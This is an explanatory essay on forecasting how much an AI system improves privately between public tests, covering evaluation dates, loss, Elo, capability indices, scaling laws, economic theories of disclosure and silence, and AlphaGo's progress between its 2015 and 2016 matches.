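# Predicting how much an AI system improves in private before its next public test

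## The question and the measures it uses

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test their systems in public only occasionally and keep improving them between tests. DeepMind, for example, tested its Go program AlphaGo in October 2015, published the result in January 2016 and entered the program in its next public test that March. How much stronger should an outsider who knew only the published result have expected AlphaGo to be by then? The same question now comes up every few months with language models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude.

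An *evaluation milestone* is a public measurement of a system, such as a match, a release with scores or a result on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). The *private interval* is the development time between the version last measured in public and the version that takes the next public test. How much a system gains in that time depends on the developer's inputs and on the *return curve*, the relation between training inputs (computing power, data, time) and the resulting score. Return curves usually show *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit of input raises the score by less than the unit before it. The system may still improve considerably in a few months if the developer multiplies the input or finds a better method, which moves the system to a different curve. Outsiders see neither change, so they may conclude from the flattening curve that a few more months cannot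 matter much. They can also easily get the length of the interval wrong by starting from the wrong date, and misjudge the shape of the curve by trusting the wrong scale.

### Four dates

Every version of a system has a date when it finished training, a test date, a date when the result came out and, if the developer sells it, a release date. The table keeps the months from the opening example and adds invented dates for training and release.

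| Month | Event | Age of version A's test result | Time since version A finished training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Version A finishes training | no test yet | 0 months |
| 0 | The developer tests version A in private | 0 months | 1 month |
| 3 | The developer publishes the result | 3 months | 4 months |
| 4 | The developer releases version A; version B finishes training | 4 months | 5 months |
| 5 | Version B meets the next public test | 5 months | 6 months |

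The private interval here runs from month −1 to month 4, which is five months of development. An outsider would count only two months to the next test if they started from publication, or one month if they started from release. Even with the right monthly rate of progress, an outsider who counts from publication would forecast only two fifths of the gain. After the test, the same outsider would overestimate the rate. From a gain of 10 points, they would calculate 5 points a month when the developer in fact made 2.

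In one real case, Anthropic issued a risk report in August 2026 about the models it had on 15 July. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November, sixteen weeks after that July date. Published reports may also leave out evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative.

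A single chart can mix release dates with evaluation dates. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), charted how well the company's models predict text. The machine-learning author Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, described the chart's horizontal axis as "release or evaluation date". The axis could hardly show release dates alone, since the chart includes an internal model that OpenAI had not released. When Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to these data by release date in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, they left out the internal model.

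### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and checkpoints

"Finished training" also needs care, because developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), which usually follows, it attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems, writing code and behaving as a helpful and honest assistant among the things models learn during RL, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, and can test, release or continue training any of them. A published score therefore belongs to one checkpoint, and the training run may have continued after that checkpoint was saved. Raschka adds another layer, the harness, which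 is the software around the model that lets it apply what it has learned. A gain over a private interval can come from a new pretraining run, more RL on an older pretrained model, or a better harness with no further training.

### Elo ratings

For games the usual measure is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Only differences between ratings matter. If d is a player's rating minus the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

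E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. Equal ratings give 0.50. A lead of 100 points gives 0.64, a lead of 200 gives 0.76 and a lead of 600 gives 0.97, so over ten games the stronger side should collect about 6.4, 7.6 or 9.7 points.

A rating applies to one game and depends on the pool of opponents used to calculate it. Short matches also give little information about the size of a large rating gap. A lead of 800 points gives an expected score of 0.99 per game, and in a five-game match, by far the most likely result is that the higher-rated player wins every game, whether the lead is 600 or 800.

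### Loss

*Loss*, or log-perplexity, measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Raschka explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the sentence one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to each possible continuation. One looks up the probability it gave to the token that actually came, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages over the sentence. With invented probabilities:

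| Text so far | Actual next word | Probability | Negative logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| I really | like | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| I really like | chocolate | 0.02 | 3.91 |

The average, 2.61, is the loss. A better model that gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 would have a loss of 2.38. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. For a loss of 2.61, it is about 13.6, as if the model were choosing among 13.6 equally likely words at each step.

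Code is much more predictable than everyday conversation. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the right token. Cotra and Denain describe the test set behind OpenAI's record as a fixed, held-out sample of the company's own codebase, so the results can be used to compare OpenAI's models with one another but not with other companies' models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thezvi points out that different data sets and tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) give different scores. Loss also describes only the raw pretrained model and, as Kaplan notes, does not depend on the RL stage.

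### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark that separates good models from weak ones this year may be too easy for all of them next year, so no single benchmark covers a long period. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model.

The method, item response theory, comes from education, where examiners want to compare pupils who sat different papers. Suppose that Ann took papers 1 and 2 and Bob took papers 2 and 3. Paper 2 links them. If Bob did better on it, he is probably the stronger pupil, and a poor mark from him on paper 3 then suggests that paper 3 is hard. With many pupils and papers, a computer can look for the set of abilities and difficulties that best reproduces all the marks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models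 on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Dates and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) do not enter the fit.

A benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, it needs about 13.

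The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the distance between those two models. In Epoch AI's benchmark data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7% on a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPT-5 scored 87%. On FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, they scored 1% and 25%.

Anthropic computes its own version of the index, the *AECI*, which adds internal benchmarks. AECI points are not equivalent to points on the public index, and outsiders cannot recompute them. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) noticed that two unreleased models on METR's chart of AECI scores have the same dates as public models and scores 1.6 to 1.7 points away from theirs. The user thought the unreleased models were other checkpoints of the same pretrained models. If so, the choice of checkpoint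 alone can produce a difference that could be mistaken for three weeks of progress at the recent rate.

### Time horizon

METR's *time horizon* expresses an AI system's ability as the length of a task, measured by how long it takes people. David Rein, a researcher at METR, explained the method to Filan in episode 47 of the podcast AXRP. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and has people with suitable expertise attempt many of them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times for each task, so that one very slow worker does not dominate. For example, times of one hour and four hours give a mean of two hours. METR estimates the time for the other tasks. The shortest tasks take seconds, such as choosing which of several files probably contains a password. Writing a short script to process a table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. Repairing a neural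 network whose internal word representations have been scrambled takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

Models succeed more often on short tasks than on long ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which it succeeds half the time. The episode gives a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, so the model should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long, though it may need far less time itself. The same model's horizon for 80% success is shorter.

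### The choice of scale

Whether returns diminish can depend on the measure. If a program gains 200 Elo points in each of three successive quarters, its progress is steady on the Elo scale. But its expected score against an opponent that started at the same rating and did not change rises from 0.50 to 0.76, then 0.91, then 0.97. The quarterly gains shrink from 26 percentage points to 15 and then 6, so returns appear to diminish.

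The ECI and the time horizon differ in a similar way. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). On their original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and by their formula a gain of 0.2 about doubles the horizon. That gain adds about ten minutes to a ten-minute horizon and about ten hours to a ten-hour horizon. So if the horizon has risen from one hour to two, a forecast of "the same gain again" means three hours if the gain is measured in hours and four if it is measured in doublings.

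Ranking two models by loss can give a different order from ranking them by capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to RL. In the oaoage figures, Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have nearly equal loss but score 130, 133 and 140, while GPT-4.5 has a lower (better) loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scores only 137. These examples are hand-picked, but *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) found the pattern across open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed loss, their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the frontier of such models did (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), a gain that tracking loss alone would have missed.

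Whether progress appears to have sped up can also depend on the measure. Epoch AI saw progress accelerate around the arrival of reasoning models on other measures, but not on WeirdML V2, where a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because recent RL training has not focused on such conditions.

A forecaster therefore has to name the measure and, if it is a fitted index, the edition. Epoch AI puts o3 at about 144 in one data set and at 147 in a later list of frontier models, with GPT-5 at 150 in both. A forecaster who took the starting score from the first and checked the outcome against the second could be off by three points because of the change of edition alone.

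## What theory says about predicting an unseen gain

Two bodies of theory help with the forecast. Machine-learning researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate a model's loss to the resources spent training it. An outsider can use them to work out what a given effort would gain. Disclosure theory, from economics, describes what buyers can infer when a seller keeps quiet about a product, and it also applies to a developer that keeps quiet about a new system.

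### The return curve

A common return curve for language models is a power law with a floor:

L = E + A·C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, and E, A and a are constants that researchers estimate from past training runs. E is the loss that would remain however much compute the developer added. Even a perfect predictor of text would have some loss, because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way. Training can reduce the rest, A·C^(−a). Each doubling of compute multiplies this part by 2^(−a), so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before.

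*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) fitted a version with no floor, since none of its models seemed to be approaching one. It found an exponent of about 0.05 for compute, if the developer has enough data and picks the best model size for each budget. With that exponent, doubling compute lowers the loss by 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute (2^20). The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes similar returns to model size and data, with each doubling lowering the loss by only a few percent.

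Suppose a developer trained a model for ten months, reached a loss of 2.50 and published it. The table illustrates what the developer might have five months later, assuming an exponent of 0.05 and no floor. A method that reaches the same loss with half the compute counts as a doubling of "effective compute".

| What the developer did in private | Effective compute | Cut in loss | New loss | Perplexity |
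|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1× | 0% | 2.50 | 12.2 |
| Trained the same model for five more months at the same rate | 1.5× | 2.0% | 2.45 | 11.6 |
| Repeated the run with a method that needs half the compute | 2× | 3.4% | 2.41 | 11.2 |
| Made a new run with ten times the compute | 10× | 10.9% | 2.23 | 9.3 |
| Made the larger run with the better method | 20× | 13.9% | 2.15 | 8.6 |

The five extra months of training bring less than a fifth of the gain from the larger run. But the larger run is equivalent to a hundred months of the old training, so the developer needs twenty times the computing power to finish it in five months. Otherwise, it must have started the run long before the private interval began.

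With enough chips, a larger training run doesn't have to take much longer than a small one. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best use of ten times the compute is to train a model about five times as large on about twice the data. The number of training steps, which have to happen one after another, would rise by only about 7%. Later experiments changed the recommended split between model size and data, but the developer can still do much of the extra work in parallel.

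Hurrying a run costs more and more, though. The developer can reach the same loss in fewer steps by processing more text at each step, but will need more text in total. Kaplan and colleagues use this relation for the trade-off:

(S/S_min − 1) × (D/D_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps and D the amount of text processed to reach a given loss, and the minimums are the smallest possible values of each. Using twice the minimum of both satisfies the equation, since 1 × 1 = 1. Reducing the steps to 1.25 times the minimum requires processing five times the minimum amount of text, since 0.25 × 4 = 1. Compared with the first run, the second takes 37.5% fewer steps and uses two and a half times the compute.

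An outsider with only a few published scores cannot tell where the floor is. Suppose the loss was 3.00 in one run and 2.67 in a run with ten times the compute. A curve with no floor and an exponent of 0.05 fits both points, and so does a curve with a floor of 2.00 and an exponent of 0.17. After another tenfold increase, the first curve gives a loss of 2.38 and the second 2.45. But if the developer adds only 50% more compute, the curves give 2.62 and 2.63. Over a short private interval, a mistake about the floor therefore usually distorts the prediction less than a mistake about how much compute the developer added.

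### Diminishing returns in training and research

People who say that returns to training diminish may mean within one long run, across a series of larger runs, or from research into better methods. A developer who gets diminishing returns from one of these can switch to another.

**Within one run**, the size of the model limits what further training can do. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the following formula to their training curves, for runs with plenty of data:

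L = (6.5 × 10^13 / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the model, and S is the number of training steps the run would need if each step used a very large batch of text. The second term shrinks quickly during training, but the first stays constant, so it acts as a floor for a model of that size.

For a model with a billion parameters, the formula implies that extending a run by half, from 20,000 steps to 30,000, cuts the loss by 1.9%, from 2.53 to 2.48. Extending a run by half from 100,000 steps to 150,000 cuts it by only 0.6%, from 2.40 to about 2.39. The loss cannot fall below 2.35 however long the run lasts. So the 2% in the table above is reasonable for a run that its developer stopped fairly early, but too high for one that had nearly finished improving. An outsider can't tell from a run's length in months which kind it was.

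In a larger run, the developer can escape that limit by training a bigger model. With ten billion parameters, the first term of the formula falls from 2.35 to 1.97. This is why Kaplan and colleagues recommended training very large models and stopping well before they had finished improving. Returns still diminish, as the exponent of 0.05 implies, and they diminish faster if the developer increases only the model size or only the data. In the 2020 experiments, a model eight times as large needed about five times the data to avoid a performance penalty. A developer with plenty of chips and no new text may therefore gain less than the compute curve predicts.

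In research, the input is the work of finding better methods. Researchers often find the easy improvements first, so each further month of work may yield less. Suppose, for simplicity, that the efficiency of a developer's methods is proportional to all the research it has ever done. A team of constant size that has worked for two years will need two more years to double the efficiency, then another four to double it again. If the total research instead doubles every year, the efficiency also doubles every year.

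Monthly research output can also rise without hiring, because researchers use AI themselves. In METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have made individual researchers more than twice as productive. In the same collection, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss whether this kind of feedback could be strong enough to keep AI research accelerating by itself. Even if it is not, last year's monthly research output may be too low a guide to output during a private interval of a few months.

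### Steady progress along a flattening curve

Diminishing returns to compute do not imply slowing progress over time, because developers may add compute faster and faster. Suppose a system's score rises by 5 points with every doubling of compute. A developer that doubles its compute every six months gains 5 points every six months. A developer that starts with one unit and adds one more every six months gains 5 points in the first six months but less in each later period, because each doubling takes longer than the last.

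| Month | Compute, doubling | Score | Points per added unit | Compute, one unit at a time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | | 1 | 100 |
| 6 | 2 | 105 | 5 | 2 | 105 |
| 12 | 4 | 110 | 2.5 | 3 | 107.9 |
| 18 | 8 | 115 | 1.25 | 4 | 110 |

Both developers are on the same curve. Each half-year, the first developer adds twice as many units of compute as before, but each unit raises the score by half as much, so the score climbs by 5 points every half-year. The second developer's half-yearly gains shrink from 5 points to 2.9 and then 2.1. If the score is s + k·log(C), with natural logarithms, and compute grows as C = C₀·e^(gt), the score at time t is s + k·log(C₀) + kgt, which is a straight line in t.

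If loss follows a power law in compute with no floor, exponential growth in compute lowers the loss by a constant percentage each year. With an exponent of 0.05, quadrupling compute every year lowers the loss by 6.7% a year. If there is a floor, only the part of the loss above it falls by a constant percentage, and the total loss eventually falls more slowly.

Published scores look more like the steady case. Ho and colleagues found that the capability scores of frontier models had risen by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). At that rate, a private interval of five months would add about 0.23 units. They point out that such an extrapolation ignores whatever drives the trend. If growth in compute slows, scores will rise more slowly even though the return curve has not changed, and an outsider will see the slowdown only after the next public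 test.

An outsider can therefore predict too little or too much from the same published data. Following the flattening curve gives too low a prediction because it assumes that the developer's inputs stay constant. The opposite mistake is to extend the straight line without asking whether the developer can keep multiplying its inputs. Over a few months, this second mistake is usually smaller, because the developer has probably already bought the chips it will use. This is less true for a run that lasts many months, whose final score depends on compute the developer committed much earlier.

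### New methods and new curves

A better method changes the relation between compute and loss. The simplest way to write this is to put a multiplier m into the formula:

L = E + A·(m·C)^(−a)

If a method halves the compute needed for any given loss, m is 2. The new curve has the same shape as the old one, with every point moved to half the compute. The developer can use the method to repeat the old run with half the compute or to do a much larger run. In the larger run, m multiplies the increase in compute, as in the last row of the earlier table.

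Many small improvements can have the same effect as one large one. Ho and colleagues, among others, have estimated how much more efficient methods become each year. If methods became three times as efficient each year, a rate invented for illustration, five months of research would raise m by a factor of about 1.6. Training the old model for five more months would raise m by slightly less, a factor of 1.5, and the developer could do both.

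Some methods also change the shape of the curve. In the 2020 experiments, Kaplan and colleagues compared the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models now use, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTMs predicted words near the beginning of a passage equally well but fell behind later in the passage, where a model can use more preceding text. A forecaster could not have predicted what a transformer could do from a curve fitted only to LSTMs, even with more data points, because they would all have described the old design.

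Part of the fitted floor, E, reflects the uncertainty of language itself, which no method can remove. But E can also include limits of the model size or the data, as the formula for a single run showed. An outsider who treats E as the limit on everything the developer might try is therefore probably setting that limit too high.

So far the outsider has guessed at the developer's compute and methods without considering what the developer does or doesn't do in the meantime. A developer that had made a large gain might have announced it, so silence may be evidence that it hasn't made one.

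### What outsiders can infer from silence

Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of an argument that it would. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of a seller of boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number in each box, cannot lie about it and can write it on the label for free. If the label is blank, a buyer should assume the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". Similarly, "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven. Buyers always assume the worst quality consistent with the label, so the seller's best reply is to write the true number.

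Economists call the argument unravelling, and it works in steps. *Module 4*, a lecture at Duke University (Jiang, 2025), describes a manager who wants to sell a firm for as much as possible. Only the manager knows the firm's value, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

1. If nobody disclosed anything, buyers would pay the average value, 1/2. Managers of firms worth more than 1/2 would then disclose.
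2. Buyers see this coming and conclude that a silent firm is worth between 0 and 1/2. They pay 1/4 for it, so managers of firms worth between 1/4 and 1/2 disclose too.
3. The price of a silent firm drops to 1/8, and managers of firms worth between 1/8 and 1/4 disclose.

This goes on until every firm has disclosed. Suppose managers stay silent when their firm's value is below some threshold T. A manager whose firm is worth T must be indifferent between disclosing, which gets the firm valued at T, and staying silent, which gets it valued at the average of the firms below T. If values are evenly spread, that average is T/2, and T = T/2 only if T is zero.

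For an AI developer, the value of the firm corresponds to the gain made during the private interval. The developer wants outsiders to think highly of its new system, for instance because it is raising money or hiring. A developer with a large gain would publish it, then so would one with a medium gain, and so on down. Outsiders who have heard nothing should therefore conclude that the gain is close to zero.

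Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product, and described the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism". Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the results, say five out of twenty. In one equilibrium (a state in which neither side gains by acting differently), the salesman reports the five best, and the buyer assumes that the other fifteen are no better than the worst of those five. If a developer's announcement lists five benchmarks, a reader could reasonably make the same assumption about the unreported ones, provided that the developer ran them and the benchmarks are comparable.

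The meaning of a developer's silence also depends on what people expected. Suppose outsiders expect a gain of 20 points from a developer with a good record. A gain of 15 would disappoint them, and the developer may prefer to keep it quiet for a while. In models where sellers sometimes stay silent because they have nothing to report, sellers who do have results withhold only those below the average that buyers expected beforehand. An outsider who doesn't know the expected gain cannot tell whether a silent developer has made no improvement or a considerable one that fell short of expectations.

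### When silence tells outsiders little

The argument holds only if sellers can disclose for free and prove what they disclose, and buyers know that the sellers are informed. Any of these conditions may fail for a developer with an unreleased system.

Disclosure can be costly. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, explains a model that Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, published in 1983. If disclosing costs c, a manager does it only when the firm's value exceeds the price of silence by at least c. The condition for the manager at the threshold becomes

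T − c = average value of the firms below T.

In the example with values between 0 and 1, this becomes T − c = T/2, so T = 2c. If disclosure costs 0.1, managers of firms worth less than 0.2 stay silent, and buyers pay 0.1 for a silent firm. A manager whose firm is worth 0.15 would have only 0.05 left after disclosing, compared with 0.1 from staying silent. If the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses, and outsiders learn nothing from silence.

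Publishing a result takes some of an AI developer's staff time, but a much larger drawback may be what competitors learn from it. Smith distinguishes results that discourage competitors from results that encourage them. A firm has good reason to publish a result showing that it is ahead in a way others cannot copy, because competitors may scale back their plans. It has reason to keep a result secret if it shows that a whole approach works, because competitors may invest in that approach too. A developer might therefore be happy to publish the score of a model that is simply large, but reluctant to publish one that would reveal a promising new method.

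Smith reports that the basic model is often criticized for treating the cost of disclosure as the same for all firms. If better results cost more to disclose, silence may even be a sign of good results. Smith cites Wagenhofer (1990), in which another party may respond to good news in a way that harms the firm. In some equilibria of that model, the firm discloses only moderate values, so silence covers both very bad and very good news. An outsider who took silence as a sign of failure would then be badly wrong when the news was very good, which is the case that matters most for a forecast.

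A developer may also have nothing to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information whose disclosure would not affect the firm's future earnings, such as a forecast of annual profits. In Dye's model, as Smith presents it, the manager has no information with probability p and cannot prove having none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for uninformed ones.

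The threshold is again the value at which disclosure and silence pay equally. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, it works out as

T = √p / (1 + √p).

If there is a one in four chance that the manager knows nothing, then T = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3. We can check this with 1,200 firms. In 300 of them the manager is uninformed, and those firms are worth 1/2 on average. In the other 900 the manager knows the value. A third of these, another 300 firms, are worth less than 1/3 and average 1/6, so their managers stay silent. The 600 silent firms are therefore worth (1/2 + 1/6)/2 = 1/3 on average, which equals the threshold. Even if p is only 1%, managers withhold values below 0.09.

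Outsiders often have this kind of doubt during a private interval, because they do not know whether the developer has finished training a new version or has run the test they care about. The developer may also have run a test and learned little from it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose test of quality is sometimes inconclusive. A seller who finds low quality keeps quiet to look like one whose test was inconclusive. According to the paper, sellers in this setting always withhold some information in equilibrium.

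Smith recommends cost models when managers clearly have the information, and Dye's model when results arrive at unknown times, as with clinical trials. By that rule, a developer that doesn't report its pretraining loss is probably silent because of the cost of disclosure, since it can hardly avoid knowing how its own training run is going. But if it reports no match against a particular opponent, there may not have been one.

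Another weak point is that outsiders often cannot check what a developer says about an unreleased model. Grossman's seller can give a guarantee that anyone can check later, such as a certificate of a diamond's weight. A claim like "the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to count. Developers' statements are often just as vague, or they concern internal tests that outsiders cannot repeat, so a sceptical outsider would treat them much as if the developer had said nothing.

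Smith mentions a model by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer (2011) in which a public release of information is due and the firm benefits from keeping the option to wait. A developer with a scheduled public test is in a similar position, so its silence in the weeks before the test is only weak evidence that its gain is small.

The theory has limits even in the field where it was developed. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain, perhaps to gain a reputation for openness or to avoid lawsuits. In *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia (2001) surveyed the research and found no comprehensive theory, only many specialised models of parts of the problem. An outsider can use these models to see which assumptions would make silence informative, but cannot get a numerical estimate from them without knowing the developer's costs.

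### Agreeing to a public test

Outsiders can also learn from a developer's visible actions. Grossman considered products whose quality is too expensive to describe or verify, such as how well a car is built. The seller can still offer a guarantee against something everyone can observe that depends on quality, such as a breakdown. Agreeing to a public test of an AI system is similar, because outsiders will see the result and a failure will embarrass the developer. The agreement therefore gives outsiders some evidence about the system before the test takes place.

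How much evidence depends on how willingly a developer with a weak system would have agreed. Suppose that an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is ready, in the sense that it would probably pass the test on the day. A developer agrees with probability 0.8 if the system is ready and 0.2 if it is not. Of 100 such developers, 20 have a ready system, and 16 of these agree. Another 80 do not, and 16 of these agree as well. So of the 32 that agree, half are ready. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

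P(ready | agrees) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

The agreement has raised the probability from 20% to 50%. If the test brought so much publicity that even unready developers agreed half the time, 40 of the 80 would agree, and the probability would be 16/56, or about 29%.

Agreement multiplies the odds of readiness by the ratio of the two probabilities. In the first case, a ready developer is four times as likely to agree as an unready one, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1. In the second case, the ratio is 1.6, so the odds rise to 2:5. With the first set of numbers, a refusal would lower the probability of readiness from 20% to about 6%.

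An outsider should therefore look at the terms of the test. A developer that loses little by failing, perhaps because everyone expects it to fail, will agree more readily to a test with a weak system. It will agree less readily if it has to pay prize money or wants to protect a record. A developer that proposes the test itself, as DeepMind did when it challenged the Go champion Lee Sedol, can choose the opponent and the date to suit its own forecast. In an invented example, if developers issue such a challenge 40% of the time when ready and 5% of the time when not, a challenge is 8 times as likely from a ready developer, and seeing one raises the probability that the developer is ready from 20% to 67%. The hard part in practice is estimating how often an unready developer would issue one.

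### Combining the two problems

For the return curve from the beginning of this section, the developer is "ready" if it has made the run with ten times the compute. Loss then falls by 10.9%, compared with 2.0% if the developer has only trained the old model for five more months. An outsider who knows the exponent exactly, but not whether the developer is ready, can't tell which cut to expect.

| What the outsider has observed | Probability of the larger run | Average predicted cut in loss |
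|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 3.8% |
| The developer agreed to a test | 50% | 6.4% |
| The developer agreed, but the publicity was attractive anyway | 29% | 4.5% |

None of these averages is a likely result. A forecaster who gives only the 3.8% in the first row will be off by about 2 percentage points if the developer continued the old run, and by about 7 if it did the larger one. Stating both outcomes with their probabilities would be better.

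Real cases have more than two possibilities. The outsider may know the shape of the curve but not the developer's position on it, because the last published score belongs to an older checkpoint. The outsider also has to guess how much compute the developer is adding and whether a new method has replaced the curve. Errors in these estimates multiply. If the outsider underestimates effective compute by a factor of 1.5 for the starting point, 3 for the new run and 2 for the method, the combined error is a factor of 9. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, the predicted loss is about 12% above the actual loss.

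The two problems also make each other worse. A developer has the strongest reason for secrecy when it has found a method that competitors could copy, which is also when the old return curve is least useful. Outsiders are more likely to hear about improvements they could have predicted anyway, such as a larger model trained in the usual way. If they estimate a typical gain from what developers choose to announce between tests, they may miss some of the largest gains.

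Even the developer, which knows its own compute and methods, cannot be certain of the result. Kaplan and colleagues found that the early part of a training curve roughly predicts the loss after much longer training, although their formula fails very early in a run. They also estimated that the loss varies by roughly 0.02 between runs that differ only in their random starting conditions, which is more than the 0.014 gained by the billion-parameter model above between 100,000 and 150,000 steps. A method that saved half the compute in small experiments may save less in a large run. Even a good forecast of the loss is not enough to predict the test result, which also depends on later reinforcement learning and on the difficulty of the test or the strength of the opponent.

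A developer that agrees to a test months in advance is therefore relying on its own forecast of whether it will be ready. In the example, the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 could describe a developer that agrees whenever it expects to be ready, and whose expectation is right four times out of five. They fit equally well a developer that knows whether it will be ready and sometimes bluffs.

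## AlphaGo between October 2015 and March 2016

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and try to surround more territory than the opponent. Professional ranks run from 1 dan to 9 dan, the highest. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, called a handicap, so players often measure differences in strength by the number of handicap stones. DeepMind tested AlphaGo against Fan Hui (2 dan) in October 2015 and against Lee Sedol (9 dan) in March 2016. DeepMind later published ratings for both versions, so we can compare outsiders' predictions with the measured gain.

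### The two matches

DeepMind kept the first match, against Fan Hui, secret and had the referee, Toby Manning, sign a non-disclosure agreement before telling him what the job was. *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (Diamond, 2016) introduced the issue of the British Go Journal that carried Manning's report. Fan and AlphaGo played one formal game each morning from 5 to 9 October 2015, with an hour per side and then three overtime periods of 30 seconds. AlphaGo won all five. In the afternoons they played five informal games with overtime only, and Fan won two.

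DeepMind announced the result and the match with Lee on 27 January 2016, when *Nature* published *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). The match took place in Seoul on 9, 10, 12, 13 and 15 March. Each side now had two hours and three one-minute overtime periods. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth.

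The last game against Fan and the first game against Lee were 152 days apart, and only 42 of those days came after the announcement. DeepMind may have had a few weeks more or less than that to improve AlphaGo in private, since it finished each version some time before its match.

### What outsiders knew

The Nature paper explained how the October program worked. A *policy network* suggested promising moves, and a *value network* estimated the chance of winning from a given position. A search program used both to look ahead. It also ran many *rollouts*, which are fast games played to the end from the positions it was considering, and averaged their results with the value network's estimates.

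*AlphaGo*, a set of University of Alberta course notes, summarises the training. DeepMind first trained a policy network on 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between people on an internet server, until it could predict the human player's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then used reinforcement learning to produce a second policy network, which beat the first in about 80% of games. Finally, it trained a value network on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play.

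The paper also gave Elo ratings for the same program on different hardware, with two seconds of thinking time per move:

| Setup | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| One machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| One machine | 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| One machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Many machines | 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
| Many machines | 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| Many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
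| Many machines | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The version that played Fan used 176 GPUs (graphics processors, which ran the networks). Adding GPUs brought diminishing returns, both on one machine and in the larger setup. On one machine, successive doublings added 557, 112 and 40 rating points. In the larger setup, going from 176 GPUs to 280 added only 28 points, or about 42 per doubling. If Lee's rating was around 3,500, as the evidence below suggests, DeepMind would have needed nearly 400 times as many GPUs to reach it at that rate.

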